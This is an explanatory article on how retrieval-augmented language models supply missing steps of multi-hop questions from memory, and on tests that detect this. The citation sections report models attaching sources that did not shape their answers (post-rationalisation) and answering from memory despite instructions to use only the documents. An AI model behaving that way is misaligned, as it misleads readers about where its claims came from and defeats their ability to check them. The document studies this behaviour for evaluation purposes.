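# How language models fill missing steps in a reasoning chain from memory instead of retrieved evidence

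## Answering a multi-step question from evidence and from memory

A multi-hop question requires two or more linked facts, each depending on the one before. "Which river flows through the capital of the country where Cervantes was born?" requires three: Cervantes was born in Spain, the capital of Spain is Madrid, and the river through Madrid is the Manzanares. A language model can take such facts from text in its prompt or produce them from what it learned in training, and a single answer can use both sources.

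Suppose a system searches a collection of documents for this question and finds one useful passage, a line from a biography that gives Cervantes's birthplace as Alcalá de Henares, in Spain. The model can stop there and reply that Cervantes was born in Spain but that the passage names neither a capital nor a river. Or the system can search again, for the capital of Spain and then for the river in Madrid, and answer "the Manzanares" with a passage supporting each step. Or the model can give the same answer without searching again, filling in Madrid and the river from its training. A reader who sees only the answer cannot tell whether those two steps came from retrieved passages or from training.

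Each factual link in such a chain is a hop, so the Cervantes question has three. Usage varies, and *Natural Language Reasoning, A Survey* (2023) counts hops by the number of contexts a reader needs, not the number of inferences. By that count, a single article that describes Madrid both as the capital and as a city on the Manzanares would cover two of the facts in one hop. Experiments that give a model one fact at a time need the finer count of one hop per fact.

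Spain and Madrid are bridge entities, meaning that each ends one hop and begins the next. *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) uses the term and gives the example of a question asking when the singer and songwriter of Radiohead was born, where the bridge entity is Thom Yorke. Evidence for multi-hop questions is hard to search for because the questions usually leave out the bridge entities. The Cervantes question contains neither "Spain" nor "Madrid", and a page about the Manzanares need not mention Cervantes.

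### Two sources of facts in one system

Facts that a model can produce from its trained weights, with no text supplied, make up its parametric memory. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) adds a second source by fetching documents and giving them to the model along with the question. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, cut a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words. Their retriever turned a question into a vector and picked the passages whose vectors matched it best, five or ten of them during training. A generator called BART, with 400 million weights, then read each passage together with the question. In one version of the system the probability of an answer $y$ to a question $x$ is

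$$p(y|x) \approx \sum_{z} p_\eta(z|x)\, p_\theta(y|x,z)$$

where $z$ runs over the retrieved passages, $\eta$ stands for the retriever's weights and $\theta$ for the generator's. Every passage contributes a score for the answer, and passages that match the question better count for more. But $\theta$, which Lewis and colleagues call the parametric memory, appears in every term. A passage changes what the generator is likely to write. It does not switch the weights off, and the same is true of later systems that simply put all the passages into one prompt.

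One search is often too few for a multi-step question, because the right second query depends on the answer to the first. In iterative retrieval, the system repeatedly searches, reads, and decides whether to search again or answer. *Hi-Q* (Kim, Park and Han, 2026) gives the example of a question that asks when a battle began but identifies the battle only by its location, the town where the performer of "III" was born. Once the system has identified the performer as Stanton Moore, it replaces the vague query about the performer's birthplace with one about Stanton Moore's. At each stage, a model tries to answer from the retrieved passages. If it succeeds, that branch of the search ends. Otherwise, the system splits the question into a part that must be answered first and a part that depends on it. In *GRASP* (Jenkins, Vinayak and Hu, 2026), the system explicitly chooses, for each sub-question,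 whether to return an answer or rewrite the search term and look again. At this point a model can use memory instead of retrieved evidence, because it may stop searching for the next fact if it can already produce it.

Parametric completion means supplying one or more hops from parametric memory when the evidence covers only the others. Lewis and colleagues found a small case of this when their system wrote quiz clues about Hemingway. The retrieved documents mattered most at the first word of each book title. After that word, the system weighted the documents more evenly, as if it no longer mattered which one the generator was reading. They then gave plain BART the opening words "The Sun" with no documents, and it completed the title *The Sun Also Rises* from its weights. *Anchored Confabulation* (Lathkar, 2026) uses the term "parametric completion" for a model filling in the remaining reasoning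 steps, and argues that one confirmed fact can make confident errors more likely.

### Whether the answer is right and whether its steps have support

An answer can be right even if the supplied evidence doesn't support every step, and it can be wrong even if the evidence does.

| | Every step has support in the evidence | At least one step has none |
|---|---|---|
| **Right answer** | Passages give Spain, Madrid and the Manzanares. The model answers "the Manzanares". | The only passage gives Cervantes's birthplace. The model answers "the Manzanares". |
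| **Wrong answer** | Passages from 2017 put the basketball player Buddy Hield at the Sacramento Kings. Asked in 2023 for his team, the model answers "the Sacramento Kings". | The only passage gives Cervantes's birthplace. The model answers "the Tagus". |

The Tagus is a plausible slip. It is the longest river in Spain, but it reaches the sea at the capital of Portugal.

The Hield case comes from a HotpotQA question that asks which team the most valuable player of the 2015 Diamond Head Classic plays for. In the October 2017 copy of Wikipedia that Yang and colleagues used, one paragraph names Hield as the player and another gives his team as the Sacramento Kings. Hield left the Kings in February 2022, so a system that reports both paragraphs accurately gives a supported but outdated answer. A model that sees only the first paragraph and supplies the team from memory gives the same outdated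 answer, without support, if most of its training text about him comes from his years in Sacramento. A grader using the original answer key would mark both answers correct.

Old documents and old memories can thus produce the same mistake, but documents are easier to replace. Lewis and colleagues listed 82 political offices whose holders changed between December 2016 and December 2018, and asked their system who held each one. They switched between the 2016 and 2018 versions of Wikipedia without changing the model's weights. The system correctly named 70% of the 2016 leaders with the 2016 version and 68% of the 2018 leaders with the 2018 version. When the dates did not match, accuracy fell to 12% for the 2016 leaders and 4% for the 2018 leaders.

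Most published scores measure only whether the answer is correct, without considering the evidence. Exact match is the share of answers identical to the answer key, and F1 gives partial credit for overlapping words. Yang and colleagues also asked systems to pick out the sentences that support the answer. Given ten paragraphs per question, their baseline model matched the answer key 45.5% of the time, but it got both the answer and the exact set of supporting sentences right only 12.0% of the time. These figures somewhat overstate the gap because people disagree about which sentences count as support. Human annotators got both right on 52.3% of a sample.

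An answer is grounded if the supplied evidence supports every hop and the model took each hop from that evidence. Anyone can check the first condition by reading the evidence. That isn't enough to check the second, because a model given three good passages might still produce "Manzanares" from its weights. Checking it requires an experiment, such as altering a passage to see whether the answer changes to match.

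### When completion is useful and when it is a fault

A general assistant that finds Cervantes's birthplace on one page and adds Madrid and the Manzanares from memory saves two searches without misleading anyone. Lewis and colleagues present this kind of use of memory as a strength. On Natural Questions, a collection of questions that people typed into Google, their system correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. A system that can only copy words from passages would score zero on those questions. Memory may not account for all of the correct answers, because a passage can hold clues to an answer without containing its exact words.

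The same behaviour is a fault in a system instructed to answer only from its documents. A lawyer who follows the citation for "the Manzanares" finds a biography of a novelist that doesn't mention the river. The answer is true, but this is of little help because the instruction was meant to let the lawyer check it. *MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) introduces a test that applies this stricter standard. Each question in its MuSiQue-Full version appears twice, once with all the evidence and once without any paragraph containing the answer to one randomly chosen hop. The correct response to the second copy is that the context is insufficient. A model that reaches the true answer by filling the gap from memory loses the point, although the same behaviour earned Lewis and colleagues' system its 11.8%.

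In *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence*, Astaraki, Saloot and colleagues (2026) measure both accuracy and how strictly models follow a prescribed retrieval loop when their parametric knowledge would let them skip it.

"Completion" describes how a model produced an answer, regardless of whether the answer is true or whether anyone had asked the model to stick to the documents. It therefore differs from "hallucination", which people use in at least two senses, for a false statement presented as fact and for any statement that the source text does not support. "The Manzanares", completed from memory, is a hallucination only in the second sense because it is true, while "the Tagus" is false and so is a hallucination in both.

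### HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue

Much of the research on multi-hop questions uses three public datasets, all built largely from Wikipedia. They differ in how they ensure that a question needs several hops and in how much of the reasoning chain they include.

HotpotQA is the oldest, with 112,779 questions written by paid crowd workers. Yang and colleagues took the first paragraph of every English Wikipedia article. If the paragraph for article A linked to article B, the two articles' paragraphs became a candidate pair, with B as the bridge entity connecting them. Workers saw both paragraphs, had to write a question that needed both, and marked the sentences they had relied on. About three quarters of the questions come from linked pairs. The rest compare two similar things, for example by asking whether two rock bands had the same number of members. All the questions were meant to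 be two-hop, but in a hand-checked sample of 100, 6 needed only one of the paragraphs, while 42 required finding a bridge entity and then a fact about it.

Those marked sentences are the only record of the reasoning. HotpotQA does not break its questions into steps or list intermediate answers, so an experimenter who wants to give a model the first hop and withhold the second must identify the hops themselves.

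In *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*, Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) used templates instead of crowd workers to write the 192,606 questions in 2WikiMultiHopQA. They drew the facts from Wikidata, a database that stores them as triples of subject, relation and object. Many questions chain two triples, such as a film's distributor and that company's founder. Others apply one of 28 logical rules. For example, a father's father is a paternal grandfather, so "Who is the paternal grandfather of John Cecil, 7th Earl of Exeter?" requires two hops through his father, the 6th Earl. *ConRAG* (2026) points out that the wording of such a question gives no hint of the bridge entity. The remaining questions compare two things, either directly or through a bridge entity for each, as in asking which of two films has the older director. Most questions require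 two paragraphs of evidence, but comparisons through bridge entities require four.

Each question comes with triples that give the reasoning path and name the bridge entity, but the paragraphs do not always support them. Ho and colleagues checked 100 examples by hand and found eight where the Wikipedia text did not match the triple. In one, the triple lists Hrant Dink as Rakel Dink's husband, but the matching sentence gives only her role as head of the Hrant Dink Foundation. A model that answers "Hrant Dink" there is correct and matches the answer key, even though its answer goes beyond the evidence it was given.

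MuSiQue was a response to a different weakness in the earlier datasets, where many questions have shortcuts that let a model skip a hop without either finding the fact or remembering it. Trivedi and colleagues cite a HotpotQA question that asks which satirical novel the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect* was best known for. The model is meant to identify the author, Kurt Vonnegut, first. But the supplied paragraphs mention only one person best known for a satirical novel, so a model can pick out the title without working out who wrote *Armageddon in Retrospect*.

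They use a simple calculation to explain why shortcuts are so damaging. If a model gets each hop right with probability $p$, and the hops are independent, it gets through a chain of $k$ hops with probability at most $p^k$, which is about 66% for $p = 0.9$ and four hops. If it can instead jump to the last hop and guess right with probability $r$, that probability doesn't depend on the chain's length. Once $r$ exceeds $p^k$, the model is more likely to answer correctly by skipping steps than by reasoning through them.

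To keep $r$ low, they built questions from the bottom up. They started with single-hop questions from five existing datasets and joined two whenever the answer to the first was a named entity mentioned in the second. They kept a pair only if it passed two tests. First, a trained model had to do badly on the second question when the bridge entity linking the two was blanked out, even with the paragraphs available. Only 26.5% of second questions passed. Second, a model had to do badly on the first question when given no paragraphs, which is a small closed-book test of what it can answer from memory alone. Crowd workers then turned the remaining chains into natural questions, such as "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?", which runs from Belfast to Northern Ireland to the pound sterling.

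MuSiQue has 24,814 questions: 16,899 with two hops, 5,910 with three and 2,005 with four. Each comes with its sub-questions, their answers, and 20 paragraphs, of which one per hop is supporting and the rest are distractors. *Single Sequence Prediction over Reasoning Graphs for Multi-hop QA* (2023) notes that MuSiQue, unlike HotpotQA, does not mark individual supporting sentences. For studying how models fill in missing steps, the intermediate answers matter more than sentence labels, because an experimenter can give a model one link of a three-link chain and leave out the others. The filtering also reduced the shortcuts it targeted. In tests by Trivedi and colleagues, a model allowed to read only one paragraph scored 64.8 F1 on HotpotQA and 60.1 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, but 32.0 on MuSiQue.

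The closed-book filter offers less protection against memory because it used Longformer, a language model from 2020, and a larger model trained on far more text may be able to produce facts that Longformer could not. Astaraki and colleagues chose a chemistry dataset partly because language models may already have been trained on parts of these Wikipedia-based collections. *LastingBench* (Fang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested how many questions models could answer without the accompanying paragraphs. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024, matched the answer key on 41% of HotpotQA questions, 35% of 2WikiMultiHopQA and 27% of MuSiQue. The much smaller Qwen2.5-7B matched it on 26%, 24% and 9%.

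Fang and colleagues read these scores as signs that models had memorised the benchmarks, and suggest that MuSiQue fares better partly because it came out later. But a model could also have learned the facts about Belfast and the pound from ordinary text without ever seeing the question, and a closed-book score is not enough to tell the two apart. Some correct answers are also lucky guesses, since 31% of the answers in the full 2WikiMultiHopQA are "yes" or "no", and guessing at random on those questions alone would score about 15 points. To account for both memory and luck, Jenkins and colleagues put each question to a model several times without documents, take the fraction $r$ of correct replies, and give a system that later answers it correctly a credit of $-\log_2 r$. A correct answer is worth one point if the model gets the question right without documents half the time, three points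 if it does so an eighth of the time, and nothing if it always does.

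## How to tell a remembered step from a grounded one

Researchers have six main ways to tell whether a model got a fact from retrieved evidence or from memory. Four change the model's input and compare its answers, one checks the steps it writes down, and one examines its internal computation. Any of them can mislead, and researchers often need the result of one to interpret the result of another.

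### Asking without evidence

In a closed-book test, an experimenter asks a model the Cervantes question without providing any passages, then asks about each of its three hops separately. A correct answer to the whole question shows that the model could have answered it from memory or by a good guess. *CRiT-QA* (Yun, Kwon and Kim, 2026) gives the example "Who founded the company that distributed the film *UHF*?", which a language model answered correctly ("Mike Medavoy") without passages.

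Asking about each step separately matters because a model can know every fact in a chain and still fail to put them together. In *MQuAKE*, Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) kept only chains in which GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, could recall each fact on its own. GPT-J correctly answered 40.5% of the multi-hop questions built from those chains, even when given three wordings of each. It could have supplied any single missing hop in the other 59.5% from memory, but someone who asked only the multi-hop questions might conclude that memory played no part in them.

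Closed-book scores also serve as a baseline. Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, runs the same questions with no evidence, with a full set of documents, with a retrieved selection, and with only the passages known to support the answer. The share of the possible benefit that a model gets from its documents is then

$$R_c = \frac{S_c - S_{no}}{S_{oracle} - S_{no}}$$

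where $S_{no}$ is the score with no evidence, $S_c$ the score with the documents under test, and $S_{oracle}$ the score with the supporting passages alone. Suppose two models both score 0.60 on retrieved passages and 0.90 on the supporting passages alone, but one scores 0.10 with no evidence and the other 0.50. The model that starts from 0.10 gains 0.50 out of a possible 0.80, or 63%. The model that starts from 0.50 gains 0.10 out of a possible 0.40, or 25%. Ordinary accuracy would rank them as equals.

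The ratio describes a group of questions, and Xia does not treat it as evidence of what caused any one answer.

### Removing one passage

An experimenter can test how a model handles a gap by deleting the passages that supply one hop and leaving the rest. For the Cervantes question, that could mean keeping the biography and a page about the Manzanares, and deleting everything that names Madrid as the capital. This takes care, because the page about the river probably mentions the capital too. A model that works only from evidence should now abstain, either by declining to answer or by reporting that the capital is missing. If it still answers "the Manzanares", it did not take that hop from the passages.

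When Yun and colleagues gave a model a paragraph about Greenfield, the seat of Hancock County, Indiana, it correctly named the county where Mark Dismore was born but could not name his birthplace. The model did not necessarily recall the birthplace from memory, since it may have used a shortcut of the kind that the MuSiQue dataset was designed to reduce.

Glockner, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *NeoQA*, studied such shortcuts using fictional news that no model could remember. They had GPT-4o write 15 timelines of events involving invented people and organisations, and news articles about those events. Each question has seven options, one of which is that the evidence is insufficient. The multi-hop questions join two facts through a bridge entity, so the researchers could withhold either the articles with the answer or the articles that identify the bridge entity.

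When given all the articles, Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-14B answered 76% of the multi-hop questions correctly. When a needed fact was missing, it chose "unanswerable" only 45% of the time. Models had the most trouble detecting a missing bridge entity. In 70% to 91% of their errors on those questions, depending on the model, they answered as if nothing were missing. They chose the right answer, which was still in the articles, without establishing that it concerned the right person.

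A closed-book test of the missing hop can help distinguish memory from a shortcut. If a model cannot name the capital of Spain unaided but still answers "the Manzanares" after the passage naming the capital is deleted, a shortcut is a better explanation than memory.

Abstention is also ambiguous evidence of grounding. Tan, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *PRGB Benchmark*, point out that many evaluations instruct the model to say it cannot answer when the documents are insufficient, which favours models that follow instructions well. A model that abstains when the passage naming the capital is missing may still recall the capital from memory when the passage is there, because no missing information then prompts it to abstain.

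### Inventing the facts

A model cannot recall facts about people and places that do not exist. Obscure real facts are a weaker substitute because, as Tan and colleagues note, newer models may have learned them. Recent news has the same problem. When Glockner and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo weekly news quizzes without evidence, it did better on the older questions. A quiz that requires retrieval for one model may therefore not require it for a newer one.

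*PhantomWiki* (Gong, Stankevičiūtė et al., 2025) avoids this by generating a new fictional world for each evaluation. Its program builds family trees and friendships, gives each character a job, a hobby and a date of birth, and writes a short article about each one from templates. A question might ask for the nephew of a friend of the person who likes birdwatching. "Nephew" counts as two steps because the articles list only immediate relatives, so the model must find a sibling and then the sibling's son. A logic program works out the correct answers from the underlying facts.

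In fictional worlds of 50 people, where all the articles fit in the prompt, GPT-4o scored 51 F1 when it reasoned step by step. In worlds of 5,000 people, where the articles do not fit, it scored 10 with a single search and 37 when it could search repeatedly as it reasoned. A single search rarely finds the articles for the later hops, and the model can't supply the missing facts from memory because the people are fictional. With real people, recall could hide some of these retrieval failures.

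*PhantomWiki* has no real-world counterpart to compare against. *SynthWorlds* (2025) instead builds two matching sets of documents and tasks, one with real names and one with invented names. It defines the knowledge advantage gap as

$$KA = P_R - P_S$$

where $P_R$ is the score in the real world and $P_S$ the score in the synthetic one. Without documents, $P_S$ should be close to zero on multi-hop questions, and the whole gap then comes from memory. If a gap remains once the model has documents for both worlds, memory is probably still helping with the real names.

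Models can sometimes guess even invented facts. Glockner and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo a sample of their questions about such facts, with four options each, without showing it the articles. It scored 24.4% on questions about how much time had passed between events, which is roughly chance, but 53.6% on the multi-hop questions. They found no obvious clues in the wording, and suspect that one language model can partly predict text written by another.

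Success in an invented world shows only that a model can follow a chain through passages. The same model may stop relying on the passages when asked about real subjects such as Cervantes and Madrid, because it can recall facts about them.

Yun and colleagues came closer to that situation by keeping the original questions from MuSiQue, with their real starting points, and replacing every later answer in the chain with an invented one. Without passages, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's leading model of 2025, matched none of the new answers. With the supporting passages, it matched 50.9% of them, compared with 59.1% for the original questions and passages. Memory may have helped with the originals or interfered with the invented versions, and the rewritten passages may also be harder to follow.

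### Changing a fact

Altering a fact in the evidence makes the text conflict with the model's memory. Suppose the passages give Seville as the capital of Spain, and also mention that the Guadalquivir flows through Seville and the Manzanares through Madrid. When asked which river flows through Spain's capital, a model that reads the capital from the passages answers "the Guadalquivir", while a model that recalls it from memory answers "the Manzanares".

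Zhong and colleagues built a benchmark that alters facts in chains of two to four. One of its questions is "In which city is the headquarters of the employer of WALL-E's creator located?" The true chain runs from the film to Andrew Stanton, to Pixar, to Emeryville. They changed the creator to James Watt and moved the University of Glasgow's headquarters to Beijing. Reaching the new correct answer, Beijing, takes both altered facts and one unaltered fact, that Watt's employer was the University of Glasgow. An answer of "Emeryville" suggests that the model did not use the new creator, and "Glasgow" suggests that it used him but recalled the university's real location.

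Most of the experiments tested methods that write new facts directly into a model's weights. After one such method, MEMIT, GPT-J recalled 96% of the altered facts when asked about them one at a time, but its accuracy on the multi-hop questions fell from 40.5% to 7.0%. Both the old and the new facts were then in the weights, so this tests revised memory rather than reading of supplied text.

Their own alternative, MeLLo, is closer to retrieval because it keeps the changed facts in a searchable store and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The model splits the question into sub-questions. It answers each one from memory, then retrieves the closest changed fact and revises the answer if the two conflict. With MeLLo, GPT-J answered 38.9% of the questions correctly when the store held the changes for one question at a time, and 14.2% when it held the changes for 3,000. *Avoiding Knowledge Edit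 Skipping in Multi-hop Question Answering with Guided Decomposition* (2025) uses a similar store, but keeps each changed fact together with the single-hop question it answers. Both systems deliberately take the changed hops from the store and the others from memory.

A model can read an altered fact and still fail to combine it with a recalled one, so a remembered answer does not prove that the model overlooked the altered fact. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, asked models whether one event causes another when one link was in the prompt and the next had to come from memory. In one example, the prompt states that heavy rain makes deserts expand, and the model has to work out whether heavy rain promotes cactus growth. GPT-4o and GPT-5 got at least 90% of such questions right when the premise agreed with what they had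 learned. When the premise contradicted it, their accuracy fell to nearly 50%, the rate expected from guessing.

How often a model appears to answer from memory also depends on how much the evidence is altered. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) replaced a number, usually a date, wherever it appeared in the retrieved passages and asked the question again. They counted a claim as remembered if the model still gave the original value. Across six open models with between 0.5 and 15 billion parameters, 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims with a clear result were remembered. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate was 4.6% when they moved dates by 2 to 5 years, 8.2% for 18 to 40 years, and 16.3% for 120 to 200 years. The model seems to use memory more often when the new date is less plausible, so no single rate describes how much a model relies on memory.

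Leftover copies of the true value are another source of error. Abbas and colleagues at first left the passage titles unchanged, so a model could read the correct year from a heading such as "2016 Summer Olympics". This roughly doubled the apparent rate of remembered claims. In about a quarter of cases, the largest model they tested, Qwen2.5-14B, gave the altered value but added the remembered one and wrote that the source seemed wrong. To account for lucky guesses, Tan and colleagues put several different values into the same documents in turn and average the scores.

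### One question through four tests

The table gives the expected answers to the Cervantes question from three imaginary models, all of which can recall every hop. The grounded model takes each hop from the passages and abstains if one is missing. The completing model uses the passages where it can and fills any gaps from memory. The mixed model takes Cervantes's birthplace from the passages but recalls the capital and the river, even if the passages contain them.

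| Test | Grounded model | Completing model | Mixed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Closed book:** no passages | The Manzanares | The Manzanares | The Manzanares |
| **Removal:** no passage names the capital | "The passages do not give the capital" | The Manzanares | The Manzanares |
| **Invented names:** passages lead from the writer Tolvan Resk to Orsenia, its capital Velk and the river Omber | The Omber | The Omber | The Omber |
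| **Alteration:** the passages name Seville as the capital | The Guadalquivir | The Guadalquivir | The Manzanares |

Telling all three models apart takes both removal, which identifies the grounded model, and alteration, which identifies the mixed model. The closed-book test and the invented names do not separate the models, but they rule out other explanations for the results. A model that fails the closed-book test may abstain after a removal because it lacks the missing fact in memory, not because it refrains from using it, so those two tests belong together. Invented names belong with alteration because they test whether a model can follow a chain through passages when it has nothing to recall. A model that cannot do this may answer "the Manzanares" because it reads poorly, not because it favors memory over the passage.

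Altering one fact in the text tests only the hop that uses it. If the altered text says that the capital is Seville, a model that uses this fact will answer "the Guadalquivir" whether it recalls the river from memory or takes it from the text, because the Guadalquivir really does flow through Seville. To test the last hop, the experimenter would have to alter the river too.

### Checking the steps and their citations

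A model can also write out each intermediate answer for a person or a program to check. *PokeMQA* (2023) uses hop-wise accuracy, which counts a question as solved only if every intermediate answer matches the correct path. If the question asks which river runs through a country's capital, this catches a model that names the right river but the wrong capital. Comparing each step with the retrieved passages shows whether the evidence supports it, but not whether the model took the step from those passages.

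Citations have the same weakness, because a model can recall an answer and attach a matching source afterwards. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls this post-rationalisation. It defines a citation as correct if the cited document supports the statement, and faithful only if the document also influenced what the model wrote. If a model recalls that Berlin is the capital of Germany and then cites a document that agrees, the citation is correct but unfaithful, and it looks the same to the reader as a faithful one.

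Researchers tested Command R+, a model with 104 billion weights that Cohere trained to give answers with citations. The model answered each question from the Natural Questions dataset using five passages. The researchers then copied a short phrase from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", onto the end of another passage and asked again. The bare phrase gave the model no good reason to cite that passage, but the model still cited it in 12% of cases (116 of 936) when the passage was chosen at random. The rate was 57% for passages the model had judged relevant but not cited, and 55% for passages it had cited for something else. These percentages are shares of the altered passages, not of the model's ordinary citations, although the paper's abstract can give the impression that 57% of ordinary citations are unfaithful.

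In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-7B and, as a control, checked how often the model cited the same passage without words from its answer added. In one case, the model named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. Khan and Bhuyan then added four words from that answer to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, even though the article about Ledger was still available. When the altered passage was one the model had retrieved but not cited, the model did this for 9% to 15% of claims on three Wikipedia-based question sets and 3% on a set based on web pages.

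The control made the most difference for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. Without the added phrase, the model cited these passages 100% of the time, because the experimenters had chosen passages it cited. With the phrase, it cited them somewhere in its answer 79% to 90% of the time, which would look like widespread post-rationalisation without the control. Wallat and colleagues report 55% for the same kind of passage, but with no such control.

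Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct final answers. Two cited about as faithfully as the original model, and one did slightly worse. The experiment was large enough to detect a change of about seven percentage points.

If a model's citation moves to a doctored passage, the model is matching words, but its answer didn't necessarily come from memory. It could have read about Ledger in the right article and then cited the wrong one. Abbas and colleagues used altered numbers, which give more direct evidence of where an answer came from. The four larger models they tested attached citations to 89% to 100% of remembered claims, about the same rate as for claims taken from the passages.

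Abbas and colleagues then tried to detect the remembered claims with a program trained to judge whether one text implies another. Its average AUC, the chance that it rates a random remembered claim as more suspicious than a random grounded one, was 0.51, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. They argue that checking whether a citation supports a claim is bound to fail, because a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. This is plausible for ordinary documents, but the altered passages in their experiment no longer contained the remembered value. An attentive reader would have seen the mismatch, so the low score also reflects a weak checker.

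### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also trace or change a model's internal computation. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) used activation patching to study Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. They ran the model on each question twice, once with a relevant document, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied one component's internal values from one run into the other and measured whether the model became more or less likely to begin a citation instead of ending the sentence.

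An early layer processed the name "Uganda" in the document, and the model then linked it to the same name in the question. Changing the values at "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or break the citation. The values at the answer, "Kampala", were not among the most decisive. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that name matching may determine whether the model cites, in a process that runs alongside answering and does not depend on where the answer came from.

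They also tested the components they had found by amplifying them by 20%. This restored more than 90% of missing citations on simple questions, but on HotpotQA it raised the share of answers that cited exactly the required documents from 0.1% to only 2.4%. Activation patching shows which components matter but not how they connect, and this study covers a single model. It also examines the decision to cite, so it doesn't show whether the model took "Kampala" from the document.

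A simpler method uses only the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next words. Abbas and colleagues compared these probabilities at the disputed number with and without the passages. A small difference suggests that the model was already confident from memory. This comparison separated remembered from grounded claims with an average AUC of 0.79, among the best of the ten methods they tried. They also deleted one passage at a time and measured how much less likely the answer became, but this method reached only 0.61, partly because another passage or the model's memory can keep the answer likely after a deletion. Probabilities measured only with the passages in place were no better than chance on five of the six models.

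### When the evidence and memory agree

Even the best of these signals mostly reflects what a model knows, rather than whether it used that knowledge in its answer. Abbas and colleagues found 220 claims for which Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original value without any passages, yet it followed the altered passage in 191 of them. The AUC was 0.65 on the 220 claims, compared with 0.81 on claims where the model could not produce the value unaided.

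All six tests have trouble separating memory from evidence because, in ordinary use, the retrieved passages usually agree with what the model has learned. If the passages and the weights both lead from Cervantes to the Manzanares, the model gives the same answer whichever it uses. An experimenter can force a difference by removing or altering a passage, but the model is then responding to a gap or contradiction that was not there before. Applying the result to the original question assumes that the model relied on the same source when the passages and weights agreed.

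## Supplying one, two or three confirmed facts to a three-hop question

*Anchored Confabulation* (Lathkar, April 2026) added facts to the prompt, rather than removing or altering them, for 160 three-hop questions from MuSiQue. When the model received one correct intermediate answer, its confidence became less useful for identifying which answers needed a better search. When it received all three, this problem largely disappeared. Lathkar concludes that one confirmed fact commits a model to filling in the rest of the chain from memory, but the experiment only weakly supports that conclusion.

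Lathkar tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. For each question, a search program picked the five best-matching passages from a collection of 6,958, and Lathkar asked Sonnet to answer from them. Lathkar ran each question four times, supplying none, one, two or all three of the intermediate answers that come with MuSiQue. For "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?", Sonnet would get only the passages in the first run. The second run would add "Belfast", the third "Northern Ireland" and the fourth "pound sterling". Lathkar also repeated the four runs without passages.

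### What PHC measures

Lathkar's wider aim was to build a system that examines an answer and decides whether to run a better search that takes more computation. The basic search was plain retrieval, the five-passage search. The better one was graph retrieval, for which a language model extracted about 15,000 facts from the passages as triples like those in Wikidata. Starting from the names in a question, the system followed these links for up to two steps, then gave Sonnet what it found along with the ordinary passages. On 500 MuSiQue questions of two to four hops, the average F1 was 0.083 with plain retrieval and 0.408 with graph retrieval.

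Lathkar labeled a question 1 ("graph-better") if graph retrieval had a higher F1 than plain retrieval, and 0 otherwise. Of the 160 three-hop questions, 99 were graph-better and 61 were not.

A program computes the confidence score from the wording of the answer, lowering it for hedging phrases such as "I believe" and raising it for a high density of names. The program does not use the probabilities Sonnet assigned to its words, and Lathkar did not ask Sonnet how sure it was.

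Parametric Hallucination Confidence (PHC) combines the labels and the confidence scores. Pairing each of the 99 graph-better questions with each of the other 61 gives 6,039 pairs. A pair counts as 1 if the answer to the graph-better question has the higher confidence, ½ if the two are tied, and 0 otherwise. PHC is the average:

$$\text{PHC} = \frac{1}{99 \times 61}\sum_{i=1}^{99}\sum_{j=1}^{61} s(c_i, c_j)$$

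where $c_i$ is the confidence of the answer to graph-better question $i$, $c_j$ is the confidence of the answer to other question $j$, and $s$ is the 1, ½ or 0.

This is an AUC, the measure Abbas and colleagues used to score their detectors of remembered claims. Hanley and McNeil (1982) apply it to radiology in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*. In their example, a reader who rated 109 CT scans for signs of disease had an AUC of 0.893.

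If hedging were a good sign that an answer needs a better search, PHC would be below 0.5. A PHC above 0.5 means the answers graph retrieval could improve tended to sound more certain than the others, a pattern Lathkar calls inversion.

Only the order of the confidence scores affects PHC. Suppose three graph-better questions have confidences of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, and two other questions have 0.7 and 0.4. Pairing each graph-better question with each of the other two gives six pairs. The graph-better question has the higher confidence in four of them, so PHC is 0.67. Adding 0.1 to all five confidences leaves PHC at 0.67. Lowering only the 0.7 to 0.55 raises it to 0.83, even though the graph-better confidences haven't changed. PHC is therefore not a rate of confident errors, and despite its name, its calculation uses no information about memory.

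### The scores with and without passages

| Correct facts supplied | PHC with passages | *p* with passages (against 0.5) | PHC without passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.613 | 0.008 | 0.594 |
| One | 0.656 | 0.0006 | 0.534 |
| Two | 0.595 | 0.020 | 0.522 |
| Three | 0.536 | 0.214 | 0.541 |

One supplied fact raised PHC by 0.043 with passages (about 260 of the 6,039 pairs) and lowered it by 0.060 without them. Only the first score in the no-passage column is significantly above 0.5.

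Lathkar proposed two explanations for inversion. Either Sonnet lacks facts and fills the gaps with plausible guesses, or it cannot combine facts even when it has them. Under the first explanation, PHC should fall towards 0.5 as Lathkar supplies the missing facts, while under the second it should stay high. The score of 0.536 with three facts fits the first explanation, but neither explanation predicts the rise with one fact.

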